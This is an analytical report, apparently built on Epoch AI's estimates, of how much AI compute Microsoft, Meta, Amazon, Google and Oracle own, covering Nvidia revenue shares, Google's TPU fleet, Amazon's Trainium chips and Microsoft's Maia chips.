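The figures match less well in some individual quarters. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia put the large cloud providers at just under 50%, but its May table puts the whole Hyperscale group, which should also include Meta, at 45%, so the two figures must use different definitions. Nvidia has not listed the members of either group, so it is impossible to tell which companies account for the difference.

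### How analysts split the total

Nvidia's figures put an upper limit on the largest buyers' combined purchases. To divide that amount among them, Epoch AI relies on estimates from Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue, to January 2025 | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: the same, 2025 |
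|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google (Alphabet) | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes sales of graphics cards for gaming. Data-centre products made up about 88% of revenue in 2024, and hyperscalers presumably buy few gaming cards. Dividing Microsoft's 19% by 0.88 therefore gives 21.6% of data-centre revenue, which Epoch AI enters as 21%.

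The two sources agree well on how the companies compare. In both, Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta and about two and a half times as much as Amazon. However, the sources are not independent estimates of the total. Omdia's count of Nvidia's 2024 sales was much lower than Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore scaled Omdia's five figures to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a share it chose to be consistent with Bloomberg's.

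It is hard to tell whether Google or Amazon buys more from Nvidia. In August 2024 Bloomberg's analysts estimated Google's share at 7% and Amazon's at 6%, but five months later they had Amazon ahead. Epoch AI gives the two companies about the same share for 2025 and considers 5% or less unlikely for either, in part because their reported Blackwell orders of $10 billion or more each would alone be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. Kress said in August 2026 that Amazon plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028.

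The evidence that Microsoft is Nvidia's biggest customer is better. Bloomberg and Omdia both put it far ahead, and Nvidia sources told The Information, a technology news site, that it was the biggest in 2024. The size of its lead in 2025 is less certain because Epoch AI had no analysts' figures for that year and kept Microsoft's share at its 2024 level of 21%. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so more than half of Microsoft's estimated Nvidia holdings depend on that assumption.

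### Checking the shares against capital spending

The assumed shares for 2025 can be checked against capital expenditure (capex). Microsoft and Meta publish what they spend on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets, but not how much of it goes to Nvidia. Multiplying a company's assumed share by Nvidia's data-centre revenue gives the company's implied spending with Nvidia, which should be a plausible part of its capex.

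Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $194 billion in the four quarters to January 2026. If Microsoft accounted for 21% of that, it spent about $41 billion on Nvidia products, or 37% of its capex of roughly $110 billion. If Meta accounted for 11%, it spent $21 billion, or 30% of its $72 billion. Both are possible, but Epoch AI found that if Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the part of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, just as Meta was spending much more on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%, which means 35% of Meta's capex went to Nvidia.

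This check can only rule out absurd estimates. Epoch AI also sketched the reverse calculation, estimating how much of each company's capex would go to Nvidia. This gave shares of 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, both lower than those it adopted. Epoch AI considers the results consistent with the analysts' estimates.

Nvidia's later figures give the lower numbers some support. Shares of 18% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google and 7.5% for Oracle add up to 54.5%, the same as the Hyperscale share in the May table. The exact match is a coincidence, and other combinations would fit as well. But with Epoch AI's figures of 21% for Microsoft and 13% for Meta, the total is nearly 60%, so at least one company's share must be too high. If it is Microsoft's, and the right figure is 18%, Microsoft bought one-seventh less in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates. Its total holdings would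 then be about 300,000 H100e smaller, but still second to Google's.

Capex is a much less informative guide to Nvidia purchases for Amazon, which also spends it on warehouses, and for Google, which spends part of it on data centres for its own chips. Google's total of about $90 billion is consistent with smaller Nvidia purchases than Meta's but does not show how much smaller.

### From a share of revenue to a number of chips

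A company that accounts for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue does not necessarily have 21% of its chips, because large customers pay less for each one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do.

Epoch AI corrects for this with a short formula. Let d be the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of sales. If other customers pay the full price P, hyperscalers pay P(1 − d). The average price across the market is

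h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − h×d).

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total chip sales uses average prices, so a hyperscaler gets more chips for its money than its revenue share implies. Dividing the average price by the hyperscaler's price shows how many more:

factor = (1 − h×d) / (1 − d).

If h is 50%, a 5% discount gives a factor of 0.975/0.95, or about 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The correction is smaller than the discount because hyperscalers make up half the market, so their discounted prices also lower the average.

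Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper-generation chips in 2024, mostly H100s and the closely related H200s. Microsoft's 21% share, for example, would be 567,000 chips. Adjusting for a discount of 7.5%, the middle of the range, multiplies this by 1.04, to about 590,000. This assumes that Microsoft bought the same mix of products as Nvidia's other customers. If the 2.7 million includes weaker chips made for China, which Microsoft had no reason to buy, the true number is lower.

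The estimate of Microsoft's purchases depends more on its revenue share than on the discount. Raising the discount from 5% to 10% adds about 17,000 chips, while each percentage point of revenue share adds about 28,000. With a share of 18% instead of 21%, Microsoft would have bought about 505,000 chips.

The conversion also treats all data-centre revenue as if it came from AI chips, but a growing part comes from other products. In the quarter to April 2026, networking equipment brought in $15 billion of the $75 billion in data-centre revenue, and Nvidia expected to sell nearly $20 billion of ordinary processors (CPUs) over the year. This causes no error if every customer buys these products in the same proportion. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers buy networking equipment in the same proportion as other customers, though it notes that they may buy slightly more because their clusters are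 larger.

### Where Oracle's share comes from

Omdia's figure of 125,000 chips for Oracle, scaled in the same way as its other figures, implies that Oracle accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. Nvidia announced in October 2022 that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100 and H100 chips. Epoch AI compares this with total sales of over a million GPUs in 2023 and concludes that Oracle's share had reached several per cent.

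Epoch AI starts its 2025 estimate of Oracle's share from capex. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and about half as much as Meta. If Oracle's Nvidia purchases were also about half of Meta's, its share would be about 6%. But Oracle leases its buildings, and it told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex went on equipment. Meta pays for many of its own buildings, so a dollar of Oracle's capex probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate to 7–8%.

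Nvidia also said that the large cloud providers bought about half of its data-centre products for most of 2025. The analysts' 2024 shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to only 37%, and Oracle was very unlikely to account for all of the other 13 percentage points. Epoch AI therefore raised the shares for Amazon and Google to about 9% each. With Microsoft's 21%, the three companies' shares add up to 39%, which leaves as much as 11% for Oracle.

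A share of 7.5% means that Oracle spent about $14.5 billion on Nvidia products, or 41% of its capex. That seems low for a company that spends nearly all of its capex on equipment and whose biggest customer is OpenAI, which suggests that the share is too small. But the May 2026 table suggests that it is too large. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together accounted for just over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. All of Hyperscale accounted for 54.5%, which leaves only about 4% for Oracle. A share of 7–8% is still a sensible compromise, but it can be right only if Epoch AI has overestimated at least one of the other four.

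## How large is Google's fleet of TPUs?

Tensor processing units (TPUs) provide about three-quarters of Google's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The TPUs alone probably provided more compute than all of Microsoft's AI chips.

A TPU does much the same job as an Nvidia GPU, but its design is more specialised. It does most of its calculations in square grids of small multipliers, called systolic arrays. Each multiplier passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Google began work on the chip in 2013, when it realised that it would otherwise have to double its number of data centres to use AI on a large scale, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). It has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018.

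TPUs are harder to count than Nvidia's chips because Google sold none until the end of 2025 and does not publish how many it has. A count of Nvidia chips alone would put Google at only about 1.1 million H100e, far behind Microsoft and Meta.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

Broadcom, a US chip company, turns Google's TPU designs into physical chips, orders them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI semiconductors to estimate what Google spends on TPUs, then divides that by an estimated price per chip to get the number of chips.

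Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that about 65–70% of this revenue comes from custom AI chips and the rest from networking equipment, so custom chips brought in $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the main buyer besides Google that year, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google.

Broadcom's AI revenue was $20 billion in fiscal 2025, including about $13 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs from Broadcom, and other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. The top of that range looks too high, because it would mean Meta and Broadcom's other customers bought almost nothing, unless custom chips made up closer to 70% of AI revenue. Epoch AI also points out that Google's capex rose by about 75% in 2025, and that TPU spending would have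 reached $12–13 billion if it rose at the same rate. This is weaker evidence, because capex also pays for buildings and Nvidia chips.

Google does not disclose what it pays for a TPU. Epoch AI estimates the manufacturing cost of each generation by adding up the processor itself, the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, the packaging that joins them, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after manufacturing costs:

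price = manufacturing cost / (1 − gross margin).

The seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, costs about $5,000 to make. With a margin of 60%, Epoch AI's central figure, the price is $12,500. The price would be $10,000 with a 50% margin and about $14,300 with a 65% margin, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at 50% than at 65%.

The evidence on margins is indirect. Broadcom said in 2025 that its margin on custom chips was lower than its overall margin, which was in the mid-to-high 70s in percentage terms. The bank UBS estimated 55% for custom chips. In March 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45–50%. One research firm's price estimates for three older TPUs closely match Epoch AI's, but outside estimates for Ironwood range from $8,000 to $13,000.

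Epoch AI also has to estimate which TPUs Broadcom was making in each quarter, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts because little public information is available. The mix of chips has a large effect on the compute total. For example, $1 billion buys about 370,000 TPU v5e chips, equivalent to 74,000 H100s. The same money buys only 244,000 of the newer v6e chips, but they are equivalent to 226,000 H100s.

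In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimated mix of TPU generations because experts had told it that production switches to a new generation faster than it had assumed. According to its changelog, this revision and slightly lower margins raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only about 5%. The number of TPUs is therefore more certain than their combined compute.

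A count based on manufacturing would be a useful check. Every TPU needs a certain amount of silicon, HBM and TSMC packaging capacity. Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of each went into TPUs in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. These estimates can confirm the number of chips only if they come from manufacturers' data rather than the same sales model. Production forecasts are a rougher check. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that analysts at first expected about 2 million TPUs in 2026. This suggests that output was already of that order, which agrees with the estimates from Broadcom's revenue.

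### Five and a half million chips, most of them slow

Epoch AI estimates Google's deliveries at roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025. Its more detailed quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, can be added up to give a total for each TPU generation. They run from late 2022 to 2 November 2025, when Broadcom's fiscal year closed.

| TPU | Speed (H100 = 1) | Estimated price | Chips delivered | H100-equivalents |
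|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 and v4i | 0.14 and 0.07 | $3,400 and $2,300 | 293,000 | 39,000 |
| v5e | 0.20 | $2,700 | 2,358,000 | 468,000 |
| v5p | 0.46 | $6,000 | 665,000 | 308,000 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 0.93 | $4,100 | 2,264,000 | 2,100,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2.33 | $12,000 | 80,000 | 187,000 |
| All | | | 5.66 million | 3.1 million |

The "e" chips are cheaper, while v5p is a more powerful chip with more memory, meant mainly for training. Google received almost as many v6e chips as v5e chips, but the v6e chips provide more than four times as much compute, about two-thirds of the fleet's total. Patel and colleagues explain that Google quadrupled the size of the systolic arrays in v6e. The chip has twice the peak speed of v5p, although it uses the same manufacturing process and a similar area of silicon.

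The fleet's total compute grew in 2025 mainly because the new chips were faster. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 and just under 2.4 million in the first ten months of 2025, but the 2025 chips had three times as much compute in total. The figure of "roughly 2 million" seems low for 2025, since the full-year number was probably between 2.5 and 3 million.

The table's total of 3.1 million H100e is well below the "almost 4 million" that Epoch AI gives for the end of 2025, mostly because the table stops at the end of October. TPUs equivalent to about 300,000 H100s arrived that month. Two more months at that rate would bring the total to 3.7 million, and rising production of Ironwood could account for the rest of the difference.

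### How much of the increase since 2024 is real?

The October 2024 estimate by You and Owen put Google's compute at 600,000 H100e or more, less than a sixth of the TPU compute that Epoch AI now estimates for the end of 2025. Some of the difference could come from changes in method. Applying the current method to both dates would avoid this problem.

By the current method, Google had received TPUs equivalent to about 470,000 H100s by the end of June 2024. That total grew roughly eightfold over the next 18 months, to almost 4 million. The change of method has not exaggerated the growth and may have made it look smaller.

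The same calculation suggests that the October 2024 best estimate of 1.24 million H100e for all of Google's chips in mid-2024 was probably too high as well. If Google had bought about 8% of Nvidia's chips by then, it would have had around 200,000 H100e in addition to its TPUs, for a total of about 670,000. This is about half of the best estimate and close to the minimum given in October 2024, though differences in method explain part of the gap.

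The January 2026 revision matters more. Without it, the TPU total for the end of 2025 would be about 2.9 million H100e. Even that is nearly five times the earlier estimate of 600,000, so most of the increase is real growth.

### A quarter in which shipments doubled

Broadcom's shipments of TPU compute doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In the third quarter, which ended at the beginning of August, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e, almost as much compute as all the v6e chips Google had received by November 2025. If all of the new chips were Ironwood, there were about 860,000 of them, and they cost around $10 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price. Google spent only slightly more on TPUs in all of 2025.

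These shipments are still not quite on pace to meet the latest forecasts. Peddie reports that forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million, with 5 million forecast for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. If every chip were as fast as Ironwood, shipments in the second and third fiscal quarters would total only 1.3 million. To reach 4 million in 2026, shipments would have to rise very steeply again in the autumn, unless many of the chips were slower models.

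Estimating the fleet from Broadcom's accounts is also becoming harder. Google now has an eighth generation of TPUs, and with the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max it has brought out four new systems in a year, according to Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). Epoch AI will need a cost and a production share for each. Google has also formed an alliance with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, which Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) describes as growing competition for Broadcom. Any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek will not appear in Broadcom's revenue.

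### Anthropic's own TPUs

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Ironwood TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI assumes that few or none arrived in 2025, because Broadcom's executives mentioned the orders that December but did not mention any deliveries.

In March 2026 Tan said that Broadcom was "off to a very good start" on one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic. Epoch AI interprets the gigawatt as the target for the year. An Ironwood chip draws up to 960 watts, and servers and networking equipment bring this to about 1,700 watts of IT power per chip. One gigawatt is therefore enough for roughly 600,000 chips, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, which is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic would own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if output exceeds 4 million as forecast.

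The $21 billion probably pays for more than one gigawatt. Patel and colleagues value the first 400,000 chips at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, because Broadcom delivers them in finished racks. At that price, $21 billion would buy 840,000 chips. A chip sold in a rack brings in about twice as much revenue as a chip sold on its own, so dividing all of Broadcom's 2026 TPU revenue by the bare chip's price would overestimate the number of TPUs.

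The 400,000 chips are part of a larger agreement for a million TPUs. Anthropic rents the other 600,000 through Google Cloud, so those still count as Google's. One gigawatt also works out at about 600,000 chips, but this is a coincidence. Broadcom disclosed a further agreement in April 2026 that gives Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, according to the business site Verdict. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic will own those chips, and it may be hard to say who owns even the first 400,000. The neocloud Fluidstack installs and maintains them in data centres supplied by companies that used to focus on cryptocurrency mining, and Epoch AI describes the ownership structure of what appears to be the same project as complicated.

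### Who else is buying?

Google has also begun to sell TPUs itself. It delivered the first ones to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, did not name the buyers but said the company had recognised a small amount of revenue from the sales and expected more in 2027.

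Sales grew quickly after that. In the following quarter, TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue roughly doubled to $30.7 billion, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google did not say how much of this came from TPU systems. If it charges at least as much as Broadcom's $25,000 per chip, every $1 billion of TPU sales represents at most 40,000 chips.

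Meta is the best-known possible buyer of TPUs. Google's TPUs now run AI models for Meta's products, and they are in Meta's own data centers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. That would suggest that Meta bought them, though a company can also host equipment it does not own. Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027, according to Hale's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (2026).

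Google has also been courting cloud companies that Nvidia backs, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026). But Patel and colleagues argue that neoclouds Nvidia has invested in, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, have good reason to avoid rival chips. Other outside customers seem more likely. *Puces IA* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that the two newest TPU models are aimed more at private data centres than at the cloud.

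Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either for its own use or to rent out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that the company's first priority was having enough for its own frontier models. If Anthropic and other buyers took a fifth of the 3 million H100e that Broadcom shipped in its second and third fiscal quarters, Google would still have added 2.4 million in six months, and its TPU fleet would have passed 6 million H100e by August.

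### Is a TPU as useful as its rating suggests?

All of these totals use rated speed, which Patel and colleagues believe undervalues TPUs. Nvidia and AMD advertise the highest speeds they can, but their chips cannot draw enough power to sustain them. Even in tests designed to push them to their limits, Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, reached only about 80% of their rated speed. Google used to make TPUs almost entirely for itself, so it had less reason to exaggerate. This argument can raise the TPU total by at most 25%, which is how much a TPU running at its full rated speed would gain relative to an H100 running at 80% of its own.

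Memory is a weakness of the TPU fleet, especially for running finished models. The v6e, which provides most of the compute, has two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with five on the H100 and six on the H200. A chip with less memory may spend more time waiting for data, and large models have to be split across more chips.

Ironwood has much more memory, and outsiders have now measured its performance. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran the same open model on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, using 8-bit arithmetic on all three. Ironwood produced less text per chip in most tests, but about 5% more when each user received text at a slow 20 tokens (word fragments) per second. Ironwood's rated speed is 8% below the B200's, so these results do not suggest that its H100e figure is far off.

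At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about 19% less on Ironwood than on the B200. This is a good reason for Google to build TPUs, but it does not increase the compute of those it already has.

The comparison leaves out advantages on both sides. Nvidia's chips can also use 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but loses some quality, and Ironwood has no hardware for it. Ibarra and colleagues tested software meant for outside customers, which is less mature than the software Google uses internally.

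None of this is likely to move Google out of first place. Microsoft would overtake it only if an H100-equivalent of TPUs did less than about 60% as much work as an H100-equivalent of Nvidia chips. A v6e running a model that needs a lot of memory could conceivably do that badly, but Ironwood did better in these tests. Google trained its Gemini 3 model entirely on TPUs, which is direct evidence that they work well for training.

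### Why does Google still buy Nvidia's chips?

Google would lose cloud business without Nvidia GPUs, because they are still the most popular choice among customers. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI also said that Google has to install many GPUs because it cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. Both are simpler explanations for Google's large purchases of Nvidia GPUs than the idea that TPUs are not good enough.

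Patel and colleagues gave almost the opposite account in November 2025, saying that Google's main problem was a shortage of power, partly because signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier could take up to three years. Both accounts may be right for different times or places. Neither affects the estimate of the number of TPUs, which is based on Broadcom's revenue and not on how many GPUs Google buys. But if power was the main problem, more TPUs may have been waiting to be switched on at the end of 2025 than Epoch AI's typical lag of one quarter implies.

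## How many non-Nvidia chips do Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have?

Amazon had about 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 920,000 H100s. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most of them are much slower. Microsoft does not publish a count of its Maia chips, and there seems to be no good outside estimate. Meta and Microsoft have probably also bought most of the AI chips that AMD has sold.

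| Company and chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: Trainium1 and Inferentia | 200,000 to 1 million | 40,000–200,000 |
| Amazon: Trainium2 | about 1.4 million | about 920,000 |
| Amazon: Trainium3 (2025 only) | perhaps up to 180,000 | perhaps up to 230,000 |
| Microsoft: Maia | unknown | unknown |
| Meta: MTIA | hundreds of thousands | perhaps 40,000–180,000 |

The first row covers only chips Amazon received in 2024. Meta gave its MTIA figure in March 2026, and the other rows run to the end of 2025.

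### What Amazon has said about Trainium

Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought, develops Trainium and the older Inferentia line. Inferentia chips run trained models. Trainium chips were meant for training models but now also run them. Trainium2 handles most of the work on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's customers use AI models.

The best evidence of how many Trainium chips Amazon has is what its executives say about the number. Broadcom's accounts give a fair idea of how many TPUs Google buys, but Amazon has no equivalent supplier. It does much of the design work itself, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Amazon (2026) put the annual revenue rate of its chips business above $25 billion in July, but that figure is little help because it includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor.

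In late 2025 Amazon had 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, the computing cluster it built for Anthropic, and planned to have a million there by the end of the year, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025). In December Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips in all, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025). In February 2026 Amazon said 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

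"Landed" could mean that the chips were running or only that they had arrived, and Amazon gave the figure five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI still uses 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests that it could be off by about 10%. The estimate is supported by Morgan Stanley's early 2025 forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, on top of the roughly 300,000 that Amazon had probably received in 2024.

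Before the announcement, Epoch AI had estimated the number at 2.5 million, almost 1.8 times the actual number. It had estimated that two large campuses were running about a million Trainium2 chips, and then had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips these were. If the estimate for the campuses was right, they held over 70% of the total, more than Epoch AI had assumed. Estimates for companies that disclose less than Amazon may have similar errors.

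Epoch AI is much less sure how many older chips Amazon has. One research firm's production chart implies about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while an estimate by Omdia implies about a million. The difference has little effect on Amazon's total, because these chips are only about 30% as fast as Trainium2, or a fifth as fast as an H100. Even a million would add only 200,000 H100e. Amazon's own designs, including both the older chips and Trainium2, made up roughly 40% of its 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Nvidia chips made up nearly all the rest.

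That total excludes Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because Epoch AI had too little evidence to estimate how many Amazon had. Morgan Stanley forecast about 180,000 for the year. At Amazon's rating of about 2.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, each chip is worth 1.27 H100e, so 180,000 would be about 230,000 H100e. That would more than double Amazon's narrow lead over Meta. But the forecast counts chips at a late stage of manufacturing, and many cannot have reached a data centre by the end of the year.

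### Do Amazon's figures for 2026 add up?

Amazon (2026) reported in April that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, more than half of them Trainium. The number of Trainium chips is about what one would expect. But up to a million of the chips could be other kinds, presumably almost all Nvidia's, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates of Amazon's Nvidia purchases.

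Epoch AI assumes that Amazon accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or $17.5 billion. At $45,000 per GPU, including networking, that would buy about 390,000 GPUs. To make up the other 1.7 million chips, Amazon would have had to receive more Trainium chips in one year than the total number of Trainium2 chips it had by February 2026.

One possible explanation is that Amazon buys more from Nvidia than Epoch AI estimates, or that its figure includes cheaper Nvidia GPUs, which Epoch AI leaves out. Amazon and Epoch AI may also count GPUs differently. A Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has counted each as a GPU, according to Epoch AI. If Amazon did the same, 390,000 GPUs would become 780,000, leaving 1.3 million Trainium chips, or 63% of the total. That fits "more than half" well, though there is no direct evidence that Amazon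 counts this way.

Garman said in December 2026 that AWS had built "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and would deploy 2 million more over two years, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. If Amazon counts each half of a GPU as one GPU, it plans to deploy only 1 million. Garman's claim to have the largest fleet conflicts with the analysts' estimates that Microsoft buys more than twice as much from Nvidia as Amazon does. Amazon could still have the most GPUs by number if it has kept many old or small ones.

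Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. This is only slightly more than the 2.1 million reported in April, although Amazon expects its capital spending to rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. Some of the extra money must be going into buildings and power, and some into faster, more expensive chips.

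Jassy's figure covers every kind of AI chip, so it is a poor measure of compute. If all the chips were Trainium2, a year at this rate would add 1.5 million H100e. If half were Trainium2 and half were complete Blackwell GPUs, it would add 3.6 million H100e, more than Amazon held in total at the end of 2025.

Amazon currently owns all the Trainium chips that its customers use. It plans to start selling the chips directly to customers in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Once those sales begin, the total number of Trainium chips will include some that Amazon doesn't own.

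### How many Blackwells are 1.4 million Trainium2 chips worth?

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips have the same total rated speed as about 365,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, which are Blackwell GPUs. A Trainium2 has 0.66 times the rated speed of an H100 and a GB200 has 2.53 times, so one GB200 is as fast as 3.8 Trainium2 chips. For comparison, Nvidia had sold roughly 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025.

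| | Trainium2 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 million | 365,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 924,000 | 924,000 |
| Cost per chip | about $4,000 | $33,000–42,000 |
| Cost of all chips | $5.6 billion | $12–15 billion |
| IT power | 1.2 gigawatts | 0.76 gigawatts |

The costs are from Epoch AI, which takes the Trainium2 figure from SemiAnalysis. By this calculation, Amazon's chips cost less than half as much as equivalent Nvidia chips but need about 60% more power, so they suit a company short of money better than one short of electricity.

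The comparison of chip costs overstates Trainium2's advantage. The $4,000 is what each chip costs Amazon and probably leaves out much of the cost of designing it, while Nvidia's price includes its profit and some of the equipment around the chip. Amazon must also house, connect and cool almost four times as many chips. Amazon says Trainium2 gives about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, a much smaller advantage than the chip costs alone would give. The additional equipment and Amazon's own profit presumably account for the difference.

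On the other hand, comparing chips by rated speed leaves out one advantage of Trainium2, which is that it has more memory relative to its speed. A Blackwell GPU has about twice as much memory as a Trainium2, so the 3.8 Trainium2 chips that match one GB200 in rated speed have nearly twice its memory. The extra memory helps with running large models, provided that the work can be split efficiently across several chips.

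Comparing chip counts across generations of the same chip can be just as misleading. Amazon expects Trainium4, planned for the second half of 2027, to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). If it does, Amazon could install far fewer chips than in 2026 and still add much more compute.

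### Why design a chip at all?

The main reason these companies design their own chips is Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU inside a GB200 system, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make. Before its release, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A company that designs its own chip can keep much of that difference. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy puts the saving from Amazon's own AI chips at tens of billions of dollars in capital spending a year.

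Those savings depend on volume, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million. The company also has to write software for the chip and persuade developers to use it. This helps explain why Google and Amazon, which can rent their chips to cloud customers as well as use them, have gone further than Meta. Microsoft also has a very large cloud business, though, so this doesn't explain why it is so far behind.

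A custom chip also gives a company more leverage in negotiations with Nvidia. Jassy compares Trainium to Graviton, which Amazon introduced in 2018, when nearly all of its customers' ordinary computing ran on Intel processors. Today 98% of AWS's thousand largest computing customers use Graviton. Nvidia would like to avoid losing business to Amazon's chips as Intel did. Hyperscalers already get a discount from Nvidia, though their size alone might explain it. Epoch AI says Nvidia invests in neoclouds and supports them in other ways so that a few powerful buyers do not dominate its market.

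Custom chips can also help a company that cannot get enough Nvidia GPUs, but only partly. TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Trainium, and both need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies produce. Trainium lets Amazon place its own orders with these suppliers, but those orders compete with Nvidia's for the same limited supply.

### Microsoft's Maia

Maia is Microsoft's AI chip for its Azure data centres. Microsoft announced the first version, Maia 100, in November 2023, but still bought nearly all of its AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. According to The Next Platform, only Google and Amazon had widely deployed their own training chips in late 2025, while Microsoft was still working on Maia.

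The second version, Maia 200, came out in January 2026. The Information had reported in mid-2025 that the chip was at least six months late because of design changes and a shortage of staff. Nvidia brings out faster chips every year, so a late chip has to compete with a newer generation. Microsoft has since gained a second source of designs through its agreement with OpenAI, which gives it access to the chips that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom.

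On paper, Microsoft's Maia 200 is about as fast as Nvidia's GB200. It is rated at about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.5 H100e. Microsoft built it mainly to run finished models and already uses it in production.

Epoch AI found only that Microsoft had deployed its Maia chips "to some degree" and leaves them out of its ownership estimates. A hundred thousand Maia 200s would be equivalent to 250,000 H100s, or about 7% of Microsoft's total at the end of 2025. Microsoft would have needed about 600,000 of them to match Google's total.

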